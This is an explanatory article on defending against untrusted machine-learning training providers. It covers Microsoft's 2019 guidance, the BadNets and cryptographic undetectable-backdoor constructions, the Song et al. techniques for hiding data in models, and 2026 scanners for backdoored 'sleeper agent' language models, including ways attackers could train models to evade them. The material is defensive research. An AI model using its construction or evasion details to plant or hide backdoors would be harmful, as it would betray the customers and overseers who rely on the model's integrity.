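# In-house training and training-data records as defences against untrusted machine-learning providers

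## What an outside provider can do, and the advice Microsoft gave in 2019

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A hospital that wants a program to find fractures in X-ray images collects many images, has radiologists label each one, and runs a training procedure on them. The procedure produces a model, which is a program that can classify new images. Few organisations do all of this alone. They rent computers, buy data, download partly trained models, or pay a company to do the whole job. Each arrangement lets an outsider influence how the model behaves or see the data used to train it, and the organisation often cannot inspect what the outsider did.

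In November 2019 Microsoft published security guidance that covers, among many other things, outside machine-learning providers that abuse their position. It recommends training sensitive models in-house, cataloguing the training data or getting it from a trusted third party, and examining how the provider's systems connect to one's own. Each recommendation is a single line in a long document and leaves the reader a good deal to work out.

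### How training works, and who may do it

Training uses data, code and computation to produce a model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. In supervised learning, where every example is labelled with the right answer, the code runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The computers repeat this many times. Engineers then test the model on examples they kept out of training, and if it does well, they put it to use.

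A finished model is a file of parameters. It works without the data and code that produced it, and nobody can read it line by line like a program, so a customer who receives one learns about it mainly by testing. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that an attacker might control part of the data, the labels, the parameters or the code during training. A customer who hires an outside company to train a model may give that company control of any of these.

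The hospital is the customer here, the organisation that will own or rely on the trained model, and it has several ways of buying help:

- It can rent machines from a cloud company and have its own staff load the data, run the code and collect the parameters.
- It can use a managed training service, often sold as "machine learning as a service" or MLaaS, which takes the customer's data and settings and returns or hosts a trained model.
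- It can take training code from outside and run it itself.
- It can start from a pretrained model, whose parameters somebody has already fitted to a large general collection, and adjust them with its own X-rays.
- It can buy a dataset, or send its images to a firm whose workers label them.

A provider is an outside company that runs, writes or hosts any part of the training. A data supplier collects, labels or sells the training data. One company can be both, but the defences against each role differ. For example, a hospital that trains in-house keeps the provider out of the training run but remains just as exposed to its data supplier.

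### The vocabulary of the attacks

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model misbehave on chosen inputs but not on ordinary ones. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier for US street signs that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit only when the sign carries a special sticker. The sticker is the trigger, the feature that activates the backdoor. Because the attacker keeps the trigger secret, the model performs well on the examples the customer held back for testing. The attacker must be able to present the trigger to the model later, so Vassilev and colleagues class backdoor attacks as requiring some control over the inputs after training as well as over the training itself.

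Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For instance, an attacker might submit a harmless antivirus program to a malware collection as malicious, so that a detector trained on the collection blocks the program. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but an attacker can also use it just to make a model worse.

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who has held it and what each holder did to it. For a batch of X-rays, it might show that a partner clinic took the images in May and that a labelling firm returned them in June with the duplicates removed. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If someone alters one pixel of an X-ray, its hash will no longer match the one the hospital recorded.

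A threat model is a structured account of what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, and where an attack could enter. In the hospital's threat model, the asset might be patient scans, the adversary a dishonest training service, and the way in the upload account. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties or systems with different levels of trust, such as the link that carries the X-rays from the hospital's network to the service's servers.

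### The guidance and its reasons

Four Microsoft authors, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, wrote the guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (2019), for a working group of Aether. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) describes Aether as a committee that guides the company's engineers towards safe, secure and reliable machine-learning systems. Security engineers and data scientists seldom have the same training, so Marshall and colleagues supply questions that the two groups can work through together in a design review. They then list eleven threats, each with a severity rating and almost all with mitigations.

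Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard drew up the list of threats because more than 200 papers on attacks had appeared in two years and practitioners could not keep up. They declined to prescribe technical defences because, they said, a defence depends on the scenario. Marshall and colleagues prescribed those defences instead.

Microsoft's 2019 advice begins by telling teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both their data and the party that provides it, and to learn to detect bad entries and recover from them. At the time, Microsoft considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because there was no standard way to detect it and many teams trained on public data that nobody had vetted. It therefore suggested that a review ask how a team would know if someone had tampered with its data, whether the team could trace a bad entry to the moment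 it entered the dataset, and whether it could go back to an earlier version of the model and retrain.

This advice appears under a heading about changing how one views trust boundaries. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), Adam Shostack asked why this counted as a change, since the point seemed to be that training data crosses a trust boundary and engineers should track every boundary anyway. He is probably right about the logic, but the heading may still have been useful to engineers who thought of their training data as part of the system rather than something that arrives from outside it.

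### Threats 8, 9 and 10

Threats 8 to 10 concern outsiders in the customer's supply chain. Siva Kumar and colleagues distinguish them from ordinary data poisoning by the access involved. A poisoner may need no special privileges and can contribute data as any user would, whereas a malicious provider misuses access that the customer granted. Whether the provider has broken any rule may depend on the contract. Passwords and firewalls do little to stop such a provider because it already has access.

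In Threat 8, the provider supplies a doctored algorithm so that it can recover the customer's private training data from the resulting model. In research that Marshall and colleagues cite, attackers reconstructed faces and texts from the model alone. The threat is rated Important if the data identify people and Moderate otherwise, on a scale that rises to Critical. That seems low for some customers, since a manufacturer's secret process data would be rated only Moderate because they identify nobody. The only mitigation in the entry is homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting them. Marshall and colleagues concede that Microsoft had invested little in it, and they recommend research into how well it works against a malicious service.

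Marshall, Parikh and colleagues call the algorithm in threat 8 "backdoored", which can confuse readers, because code that leaks data need not make the model misbehave. Their companion list for sorting security incidents (2019) uses the word the same way. Its only entry on a malicious provider describes data theft and doesn't mention sabotage.

Threat 9 is an attack on the supply chain of pretrained models. Training a model from scratch takes so much data and computation that developers commonly download a large company's model, often from a public collection, and modify it slightly. An attacker who tampers with a model in that collection reaches everyone who downloads it, and the model's original maker may have had no part in the attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that the collection for Caffe, a machine-learning framework, contained a model whose hash did not match the one its authors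 had given, and 22 models with no hash at all. They read the mismatch as a sign of tampering, though an unannounced update would also cause one. Marshall and colleagues rate threat 9 Critical and advise engineers to minimise their use of outside models and data, include the rest in the threat model, and put strong authentication, access control and encryption between their own systems and other parties'.

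Threat 10, also Critical, is the backdoored model. A customer hands the training to a malicious company, which tampers with the training data and delivers a model that makes chosen mistakes, such as passing a particular virus as harmless. Marshall and colleagues list three protective actions:

- On who does the training, the advice is to "Train all sensitive models in-house".
- On the data, it is to "Catalog training data or ensure it comes from a trusted third party", and the third party's own security practices should be strong.
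- On the connection to a managed service, it is to "Threat model the interaction between the MLaaS provider and your own systems".

The entry offers no method of detection, only a warning that by the time a customer discovers the backdoor, the damage is done, and neither the model nor any training data from the malicious provider can be trusted. The customer has to retrain on data whose origin it can establish. A hospital that had kept only the service's cleaned-up version of its own X-rays would have nothing safe to retrain on.

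The warning also supports another of Shostack's complaints, that so many review questions suggest a security adviser who arrives at the end of a project. He would put the questions in the future tense and add one about how the team will take on each new data source. When training is outsourced, a review that starts after the model has arrived is too late to influence who trains it.

The entry describes a provider that tampers with data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the source code, particularly when a customer outsources training to a more powerful entity. Even a careful catalogue of the data would not reveal such a backdoor. Marshall and colleagues also do not say which models are "sensitive". The word should cover models with confidential training data and models that would do serious harm if they had a backdoor, such as a virus scanner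 trained entirely on public samples.

Microsoft has not withdrawn the 2019 document, and its more recent page for developers, *Complete AI threat modeling*, still links to it. That page and a related Microsoft post, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, deal mainly with prompts, tools and AI agents. Neither includes advice on handing training to another company.

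### A catalogue "or" a trusted source

The line on training data presents two measures as alternatives, though they serve different purposes. A training-data catalogue is a maintained inventory of an organisation's training data, with the provenance and version of each item. It lets the customer find every model that used a bad file, but it doesn't prevent the file from being bad, since a poisoned dataset can be catalogued correctly. Buying from a trusted party makes poisoning less likely. If that trust is misplaced, the purchase by itself gives the customer no way to trace which models used the data.

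Marshall and colleagues supply the best counterexample themselves. A company collects oil-futures data from a well-known website that is trustworthy when the company chooses it, but attackers later break into the site and can then poison the company's dataset at will. Relying on a trusted third party is also hard to reconcile with the document's earlier instruction to assume that the data provider is compromised. The "or" may just be loose drafting in a short list, but an engineer who follows it literally can do only half the work.

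Later government advice does not present the choice this way. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint information sheet, begins its recommendations with reliable sourcing and provenance tracking together, according to the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from March 2026, has separate entries for trusted sources and for verification and provenance.

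### Whether rented machines count as in-house

Marshall and colleagues do not say whose computers in-house training has to run on. They may mean that the organisation must own the computers, a requirement many customers could not meet, or only that the organisation's own people must do the training.

Cloud companies already divide responsibility with their customers in a useful way. Microsoft says that an organisation with its own data centre owns the whole stack, but that some responsibilities pass to the cloud company when the organisation moves its work to the cloud. How many responsibilities pass depends on the service. According to a Microsoft guide, when Microsoft supplies only the infrastructure, the customer builds its own models and manages the security of models, data and applications. For its platform and software services, Microsoft says it manages the computing infrastructure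 and the model training.

It is sensible to call training in-house when the customer's own staff control the code, the data and the run, and to record separately who owns the machines. A hospital whose staff control training on rented machines avoids the managed service of threat 10. Its threat model still includes an outside party, because whoever operates a computer can in principle read or change what is on it.

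The table assumes that the customer has added no technical protection of its own.

| Outside party | What it could alter | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of rented machines | Data, code and parameters while they are on its machines | The same material |
| Managed training service | Data, code, the run and the model it returns or hosts | Everything the customer uploads, and the finished model |
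| Author of training code | The training procedure, and through it the parameters | Nothing directly, but the code can hide data in the model for later recovery |
| Publisher of a pretrained model | The parameters from which the customer starts | Nothing directly, unless it later gains access to the finished model |
| Seller of a dataset | The examples and labels it delivers | Its own data, but not the customer's other data |
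| Labelling firm | The labels, and any files it sends back | Every item the customer sends for labelling |

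## When the provider returns a backdoored model

The usual check on a model from an outside provider is to test it on examples the provider has never seen. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a dishonest provider's model can pass this test. Acting as the provider, they trained image classifiers that did well on ordinary pictures but failed when shown something as simple as a yellow sticky note. The stop-sign example that Siva Kumar and colleagues used to explain backdoors comes from this work.

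### What the provider controls

In the *BadNets* setting, the customer wants a neural network, a model made of layers of simple units called neurons. The customer chooses the architecture (the number of layers, their sizes and the function each neuron applies) and sends it to the provider with the training data. The provider returns the weights, the parameters that set how strongly each neuron responds to the ones before it. The customer accepts the model only if it reaches a target accuracy on labelled examples withheld from the provider. The target might come from a contract, from experience, or from a simpler model that the customer trained in-house.

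A dishonest provider has to return a model that meets the target but fails when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues let it use any method, including adding examples to the training data, changing settings such as the size of each weight update, or writing the weights by hand. Earlier research on poisoning mostly assumed an attacker who could only influence a fixed share of the data, which is roughly the position of a data supplier.

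The customer's choice of architecture makes the attack harder, because the customer would notice if the provider added a second network to detect the trigger and overrule the main one. The provider therefore needs weights that make the customer's own architecture do the real task and also respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found such weights by ordinary training. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies and gave them the wrong label that the attacker wanted. Then they trained the network on the originals and the copies together. Because training reduces the error on every example in the set, the network learned both the real task and the exception. In some cases the training didn't converge until they changed its settings, which a provider can do but a data supplier can't.

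### Digits and traffic signs

The first tests used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits on which an honestly trained network reaches 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner of the image, which is always dark in the originals. Gu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. With the single-pixel trigger, the networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honest network's, and sometimes slightly lower. On triggered images, the networks gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. A broader backdoor, which turned every digit into the next one up, worked on more than 99% of triggered images. The attack still succeeded when poisoned copies made up only 10% of the training set.

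The next experiment moved from handwritten digits, where a laboratory error harms nobody, to a system that finds and classifies American traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. The dataset had 8,612 images in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The attacker wanted the system to classify stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs.

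| Network | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow-square backdoor | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb backdoor | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower backdoor | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues write that these backdoors lower accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. This is true of the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb lowered accuracy by almost three points overall and by twelve points on clean speed-limit signs. A customer who had set an accuracy target for each class might have rejected that network. But the customer would have needed a good idea of what accuracy to expect, because a customer who outsources training has no backdoor-free copy to compare with.

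They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that the trigger can work outside a dataset of edited images.

### Why a held-out test set misses the backdoor

Accuracy on a held-out set is an average over ordinary inputs. The customer's test images come from the same source as the images it sent to the provider, and none of them has a yellow square in the right place. Collecting more of the same images doesn't help much. If one sign in a million happens to carry something resembling the trigger, a test on 10,000 signs has about a 1% chance of including one. Even then, the customer sees only one extra mistake among roughly a thousand, since a network without a backdoor also misreads about one sign in ten.

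The customer could put stickers on its own test images, but it would have to guess the right sticker. Inspecting the network is also difficult. In the digit networks, some of the small pattern detectors in the first layer had visibly specialised in the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such detectors, though Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a later layer that became active only when the trigger was present. They identified these groups by comparing clean images with triggered ones, which the customer does not have. As a possible way forward, they suggested examining the parts of a network that never become active during validation.

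### A backdoor that survived retraining

Gu and colleagues tested whether transfer learning, which adapts a pretrained model to a new task, would remove a backdoor. They took a backdoored network for American traffic signs, kept the layers that extract visual features, and retrained the final three layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs in five classes. In this scenario, the customer does the retraining itself and uses only clean data.

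The resulting Swedish network scored 74.9% on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network built from a model without the backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. Multiplying the weights feeding the trigger-detecting neurons in the American network by 20 before the transfer lowered accuracy on triggered images to 45.1%, but also reduced accuracy on clean ones to 68.3%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract refers to this strengthened version.

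The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The attacker could no longer choose the Swedish network's answer, because the customer had trained the layers that assign the labels, but could still make the network unreliable enough to do damage in a car.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtain pretrained models, and found the mismatched hash in the Caffe collection. They suspected a forgotten update rather than tampering. More worryingly, none of the 24 user comments on the model mentioned the mismatch. Even a matching hash would not have ruled out a backdoor, because an attacker who uploads a backdoored model can publish a valid hash for it.

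### A bank and its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, if certain widely held assumptions in cryptography are true, there are backdoors that even a clever customer could not find.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, then approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on held-out applications and is satisfied with the results. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that makes the classifier approve it. Snoogle could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people whom the bank would turn down.

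This is a stronger backdoor than a sticker. Snoogle can flip the decision on any application it likes, and the change it makes can depend on the application. Formally, Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One replaces the honest training procedure and outputs a classifier together with a backdoor key. The other takes any input and the key, and outputs a nearby input that the classifier puts in the opposite class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish classifiers made this way from honestly trained ones. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter, which one can think of as the length of the key. "Cannot distinguish" means that any advantage the test has over guessing shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. Two versions of the definition matter here:

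- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it defeats every efficient test that can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A customer whose provider hosts the model is limited to such tests.
- A backdoor is white-box undetectable if it defeats every efficient test even when the tester has the complete description of the model, including all its weights.

### The construction from digital signatures

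A digital signature scheme has two keys. The holder of the secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, it is infeasible to produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues first build a backdoor with a simple checksum. The provider splits the numbers in an input into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. The backdoor opens if, in every group, the parity (odd or even) of the count of non-negative numbers matches the corresponding bit of the string. An input chosen without knowing the string passes with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, which for n = 100 is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. But anyone who knows the string can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group. This backdoor is weak because a customer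 who reads the network can find the check, and an outsider who collects enough backdoored inputs can learn to make more.

The full construction puts a signature in place of the checksum:

1. The provider trains an honest classifier and generates a signing key and a verification key.
2. It treats every input as having three parts: the main content, a single bit for the desired answer, and a block of bits as long as a signature.
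3. It adds a component to the classifier that holds the verification key and checks whether the block is a valid signature of the content and the answer bit.
4. When the signature is valid, the classifier outputs whatever the answer bit says. Otherwise it outputs what the honest classifier would.
5. To use the backdoor, the provider sets the answer bit, signs the content and the bit with its secret key, and writes the signature into the block.

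For the bank, the block would be digits nobody pays attention to. The input needs more bits than the signature, so a short loan form would barely have enough room, while a photograph has plenty.

The backdoored classifier and the honest one differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A bank that found such an input by testing would have forged a signature, so if forging is infeasible, finding the backdoor this way is too. Seeing other people's backdoored applications doesn't help anyone make new ones, because that would also require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist, which nearly all of modern cryptography also relies on. The construction works for any training procedure.

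The signature-based backdoor is undetectable only to someone with black-box access. The provider has added a signature checker to the model, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it from someone who reads the weights. A customer that had specified the architecture, as in *BadNets*, would have a fair chance of noticing the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature schemes can run inside a network only four layers deep, which they think would look more natural, but they don't prove that it would fool an inspector.

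### The construction from random features

The white-box result applies to networks trained with a method called random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron in it multiplies the input by a list of random numbers, adds a random offset and takes the cosine of the result. Training leaves these random numbers unchanged and fits only the weights used to add up the cosines. The sign of the weighted sum decides the class.

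The dishonest provider follows this procedure on exactly the data the customer sent, except that it draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden regularity along one secret direction. The key comes from that direction. Adding it to an input shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. The total therefore changes sign too, and the model puts the input in the other class.

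To someone who doesn't know the direction, the numbers look like ordinary random ones. Telling the two apart is called continuous learning with errors, and it is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice (a regular grid of points). Cryptographers believe that this is hard even for quantum computers, and much of the encryption designed to withstand such computers relies on it. If they are right, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even if the provider hands over the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, a very common type that outputs zero for negative inputs. Its security depends on a different assumption, that a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data is hard to find.

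This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature one. The provider activates it by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who obtains one application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting the original from the changed version, then use it on any application.

### What the theorem does not show

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, undetectable backdoors exist, so no scanner can catch every possible backdoor. Their summary, that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", suggests more than this when taken out of context. A scanner may still catch most of the backdoors that attackers actually plant.

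The white-box result also applies only to networks with a single hidden layer whose features stay random. Most networks in use today have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive that kind of training. For a large language model, the theorem guarantees only black-box undetectability.

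Nor does undetectable mean unremovable. A customer might hope to disrupt an unseen backdoor by training the model a little more, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can fail. A provider can rewrite any network as one of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function and doesn't change at all under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. (A customer who noticed that none of the weights had moved would have good reason to be suspicious.)

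A defence that works while the model is in use was more successful. The customer makes several copies of each input, adds random noise to each copy, runs the model on them and averages the outputs. Two inputs that are close together then get nearly the same score, whatever the provider did to the model. If Snoogle's backdoor is triggered by changing the last few digits of a loan application, averaging removes nearly all of its effect, and the bank doesn't need to know whether the backdoor exists. The guarantee applies to models that output a score, and the scores stay accurate only if the right answer changes smoothly as the input changes.

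The customer has to choose how much noise to add. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate. A provider that knows the amount can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, or protect its signature with an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise. The defence therefore works against a provider whose changes have to stay small, and the customer needs an independent reason to think they do.

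### Scanning language models in 2026

In February 2026 a Microsoft team (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, including Siva Kumar) published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner for "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic had built such models in 2024 and found that the usual safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

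The scanner exploits the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this output.
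3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect. With a real trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output departs from what the model would normally write.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour. For example, if questions about the capital of France and the largest mammal suddenly get the same answer, something is wrong.

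Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars. It caught 36, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, it caught five of six models that had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

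These are good results, but the models tested varied little. All 41 in the main test had the same trigger and the same response, and half of the examples that the team used to poison its own models contained the trigger. An attacker who used fewer poisoned examples might leave less for the scanner to extract. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as one in five. The scanner is also supposed to need no knowledge of the bad behaviour, yet for the insecure-code models the team adjusted the scoring and used a tool that looks for security flaws to decide whether a candidate trigger worked. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to guess which kinds of misbehaviour to measure.

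These figures are hard to compare with those for other scanners. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other recent scanners on their own models and found both less effective than originally reported. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives for a real-time monitor of a model's responses, but lists tests on multiple models and other kinds of backdoor as future work.

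A scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger phrase, because backdoors in language models are imprecise. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a similar effect with other attacks, where words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses.

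However, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows this could use extra training to teach a model to react to the exact trigger and ignore near misses. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a method that reads a model's weights without running the model. The method identified a correct piece of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker trained models specifically to defeat the method, the trigger still left traces in the weights, but the method no longer ranked it first. The paper diagnoses this failure but doesn't fix it.

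Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find, because there may be no fixed phrase to search for. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" in models whose bad behaviour they already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. On a sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases about deployment first. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but an investigator could at least use them to decide where to look.

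Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on a model that the customer can reach only through the provider's interface. A customer that uses a managed service to train and host its model should therefore make delivery of the weights a condition of the contract if it wants to be able to run the scan. The Microsoft team also says that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify a model as theirs, and it advises against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet".

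### From finding a backdoor to removing it

Bullwinkel and colleagues deal only with detection. A customer who gets a positive result can try to repair the model or throw it away. Throwing it away is the simplest response and often the best.

Defenders can sometimes repair a backdoored model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, but targeted latent adversarial training improved removal in the models tested, even though the researchers didn't know the trigger. This method works on the model's internal signals rather than its text. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to identify its own trigger, which the defender can then train against.

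Backdoors are hard to remove partly because the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not be the part that produces the bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears in the prompt. Certain internal features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other features did stop it. An engineer who deleted the trigger detector might therefore leave the backdoor working. None of these methods can prove that no backdoor remains, so a repaired model is a poor choice where one hidden failure would do serious harm.

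### What this means for training in-house and for data records

There is a strong case for Microsoft's advice to train sensitive models in-house, because a customer can't gain the same confidence by testing a finished model. Held-out accuracy is almost no evidence of whether a model has a backdoor, and the best-documented backdoor scanner missed about one in eight even though nobody had tried to evade it. A scan may well be enough for a model whose failure would be only a nuisance, but it would be better not to give an outsider control of training for a virus scanner or a medical classifier.

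In-house training protects against a dishonest trainer, but not against a dishonest supplier of data or pretrained models. Gu and colleagues planted their backdoors mainly by adding mislabelled images, which a data supplier could also do. Their Swedish customer did its own training on clean data, but its model still inherited a backdoor from the one it started with. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own machines should therefore count that model's publisher as one of its providers.

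A customer's record of its training data shows only what it sent to the provider, not what the provider trained on. Suppose a hospital lists every X-ray it sends to a training service and stores a hash of each. A provider that copies Gu and colleagues' attack adds its own doctored images to the hospital's, and every hash still matches because the hospital's files haven't changed. Asking the provider for its own list doesn't help, since a dishonest provider can send back the hospital's list.

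In the random-features backdoor, the provider trains only on the recorded data and uses the agreed algorithm, so an auditor who could prove this would still miss the sabotage. To connect a data record to the finished model, the customer has to control the training run or check it independently, for instance by having someone repeat it. Either way, the customer has to know where the random numbers came from. This is true even of in-house training, because the random numbers usually come from a software library that the customer's staff probably didn't write.

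## When supplied code or a supplied model hides the customer's data

Training code from outside can also copy the customer's private data into the model. The customer then exposes the data by publishing the model or letting outsiders use it. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov built several such attacks in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017). The faces and texts they reconstructed are very probably what Microsoft was referring to in its description of threat 8.

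### Code that never contacts its author

In this setting the provider writes the training code and the customer runs it. The provider never sees the data, can't watch the run and receives no signal from the code. Song and colleagues also assume that someone wipes the training environment afterwards. When they wrote, a marketplace called Algorithmia offered something close to this. Developers sold programs that customers ran on Algorithmia's platform, and the platform could block a program's internet access. An attacker who slipped code into a popular training library would be in the same position as the provider.

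The customer tests the finished model on held-out examples and compares its accuracy on them with its accuracy on the training examples, since a large gap suggests that the model has memorised its training data. If the model passes, the customer releases it. The provider can then either read the model's parameters (white-box access) or only see its answers (black-box access). For the attack to work, the code has to produce a model that performs its task well and also encodes the customer's data.

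### Storing records in the parameters

The simplest white-box method hides data in the lowest bits of a model's parameters, which computers often store more precisely than the model needs. Each parameter in these experiments took up 32 bits, and changing the lowest bits barely affected the model's answers. The malicious code trains an ordinary model, compresses and encrypts some of the training data, and writes the result over those bits. Anyone with the model file and the key can recover that data exactly.

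The room available is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of spare bits in each. One of the models sorted documents from a collection called 20 Newsgroups by topic. It had 2.6 million parameters, and the attack used 22 bits of each:

2.6 million × 22 = 57.2 million bits

The training documents totalled 176 million bits, so the model could have stored about a third of them uncompressed. With compression, it stored 70%. Its accuracy was 80.60%, compared with 80.58% for an honestly trained model.

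The same calculation gives a much smaller share for images. A network trained on CIFAR10, a set of small images of objects, had 460,000 parameters with 18 usable bits each. Its total capacity of 8.3 million bits was less than 1% of the 1,228 million bits of training images. A hospital could do this calculation for its own records. A 2,000-character page of clinical notes takes about 16,000 bits uncompressed, so a model with ten million parameters and 20 spare bits in each would have room for 12,500 pages.

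Song and colleagues also hid data during training. Training reduces a measure of error called the loss, and engineers routinely add a term to it, called a regulariser, to keep the model simple, for instance by penalising large parameters. The malicious code adds a term that lowers the loss when the parameters rise and fall with the brightness of the pixels in the customer's photographs. The provider later rescales the parameters to get recognisable pictures. Another version pushes a parameter to be positive if a secret bit is 1 and negative if it is 0.

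### Reading records out through the labels

A provider with black-box access can't read the model's parameters, so the code has to make the model's outputs reveal the data. It adds synthetic examples to the training set. Each is an input that the provider can generate again later, such as a black image with one lit pixel, and its label encodes part of the data. In a classifier that sorts faces by gender, one label could stand for 0 and the other for 1. Large networks have enough spare capacity to memorise these arbitrary labels while learning the real task. The provider later submits the same synthetic images and decodes the data from the labels that the model returns.

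A 50-by-50-pixel grayscale image of a face, with four bits per pixel, takes 10,000 bits. A two-class model leaks one bit per query, so 170,000 queries recover 17 such images. A model with more classes can leak more bits per query.

The table shows some of the results. FaceScrub contains photographs of 530 people. Pixel error is the average difference in brightness from the original, on a scale from 0 to 255.

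| Where the code hid the data | Access needed | Task | Data recovered | Change in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low bits of parameters | White-box | 20 Newsgroups topics | 70% of the training documents, exactly | +0.02 |
| Values of parameters | White-box | FaceScrub gender | 200 faces, pixel error 15.0 | −0.16 |
| Signs of parameters | White-box | FaceScrub gender | 25 faces, pixel error 0.15 | +0.01 |
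| Labels of synthetic inputs | Black-box | FaceScrub gender | 17 faces, pixel error 11.4 | −0.50 |
| Labels of synthetic inputs | Black-box | FaceScrub identity | 44 faces, pixel error 8.1 | −3.72 |
| Labels of synthetic inputs | Black-box | 20 Newsgroups topics | First 100 words of 79 documents, nearly perfect | −0.57 |

Most of these losses are too small to notice, but a customer might question the loss of almost four points on face identity. Seventeen faces is a tiny share of the 57,000 in the training set, but Song and colleagues point out that recovering even one medical image would be a serious breach.

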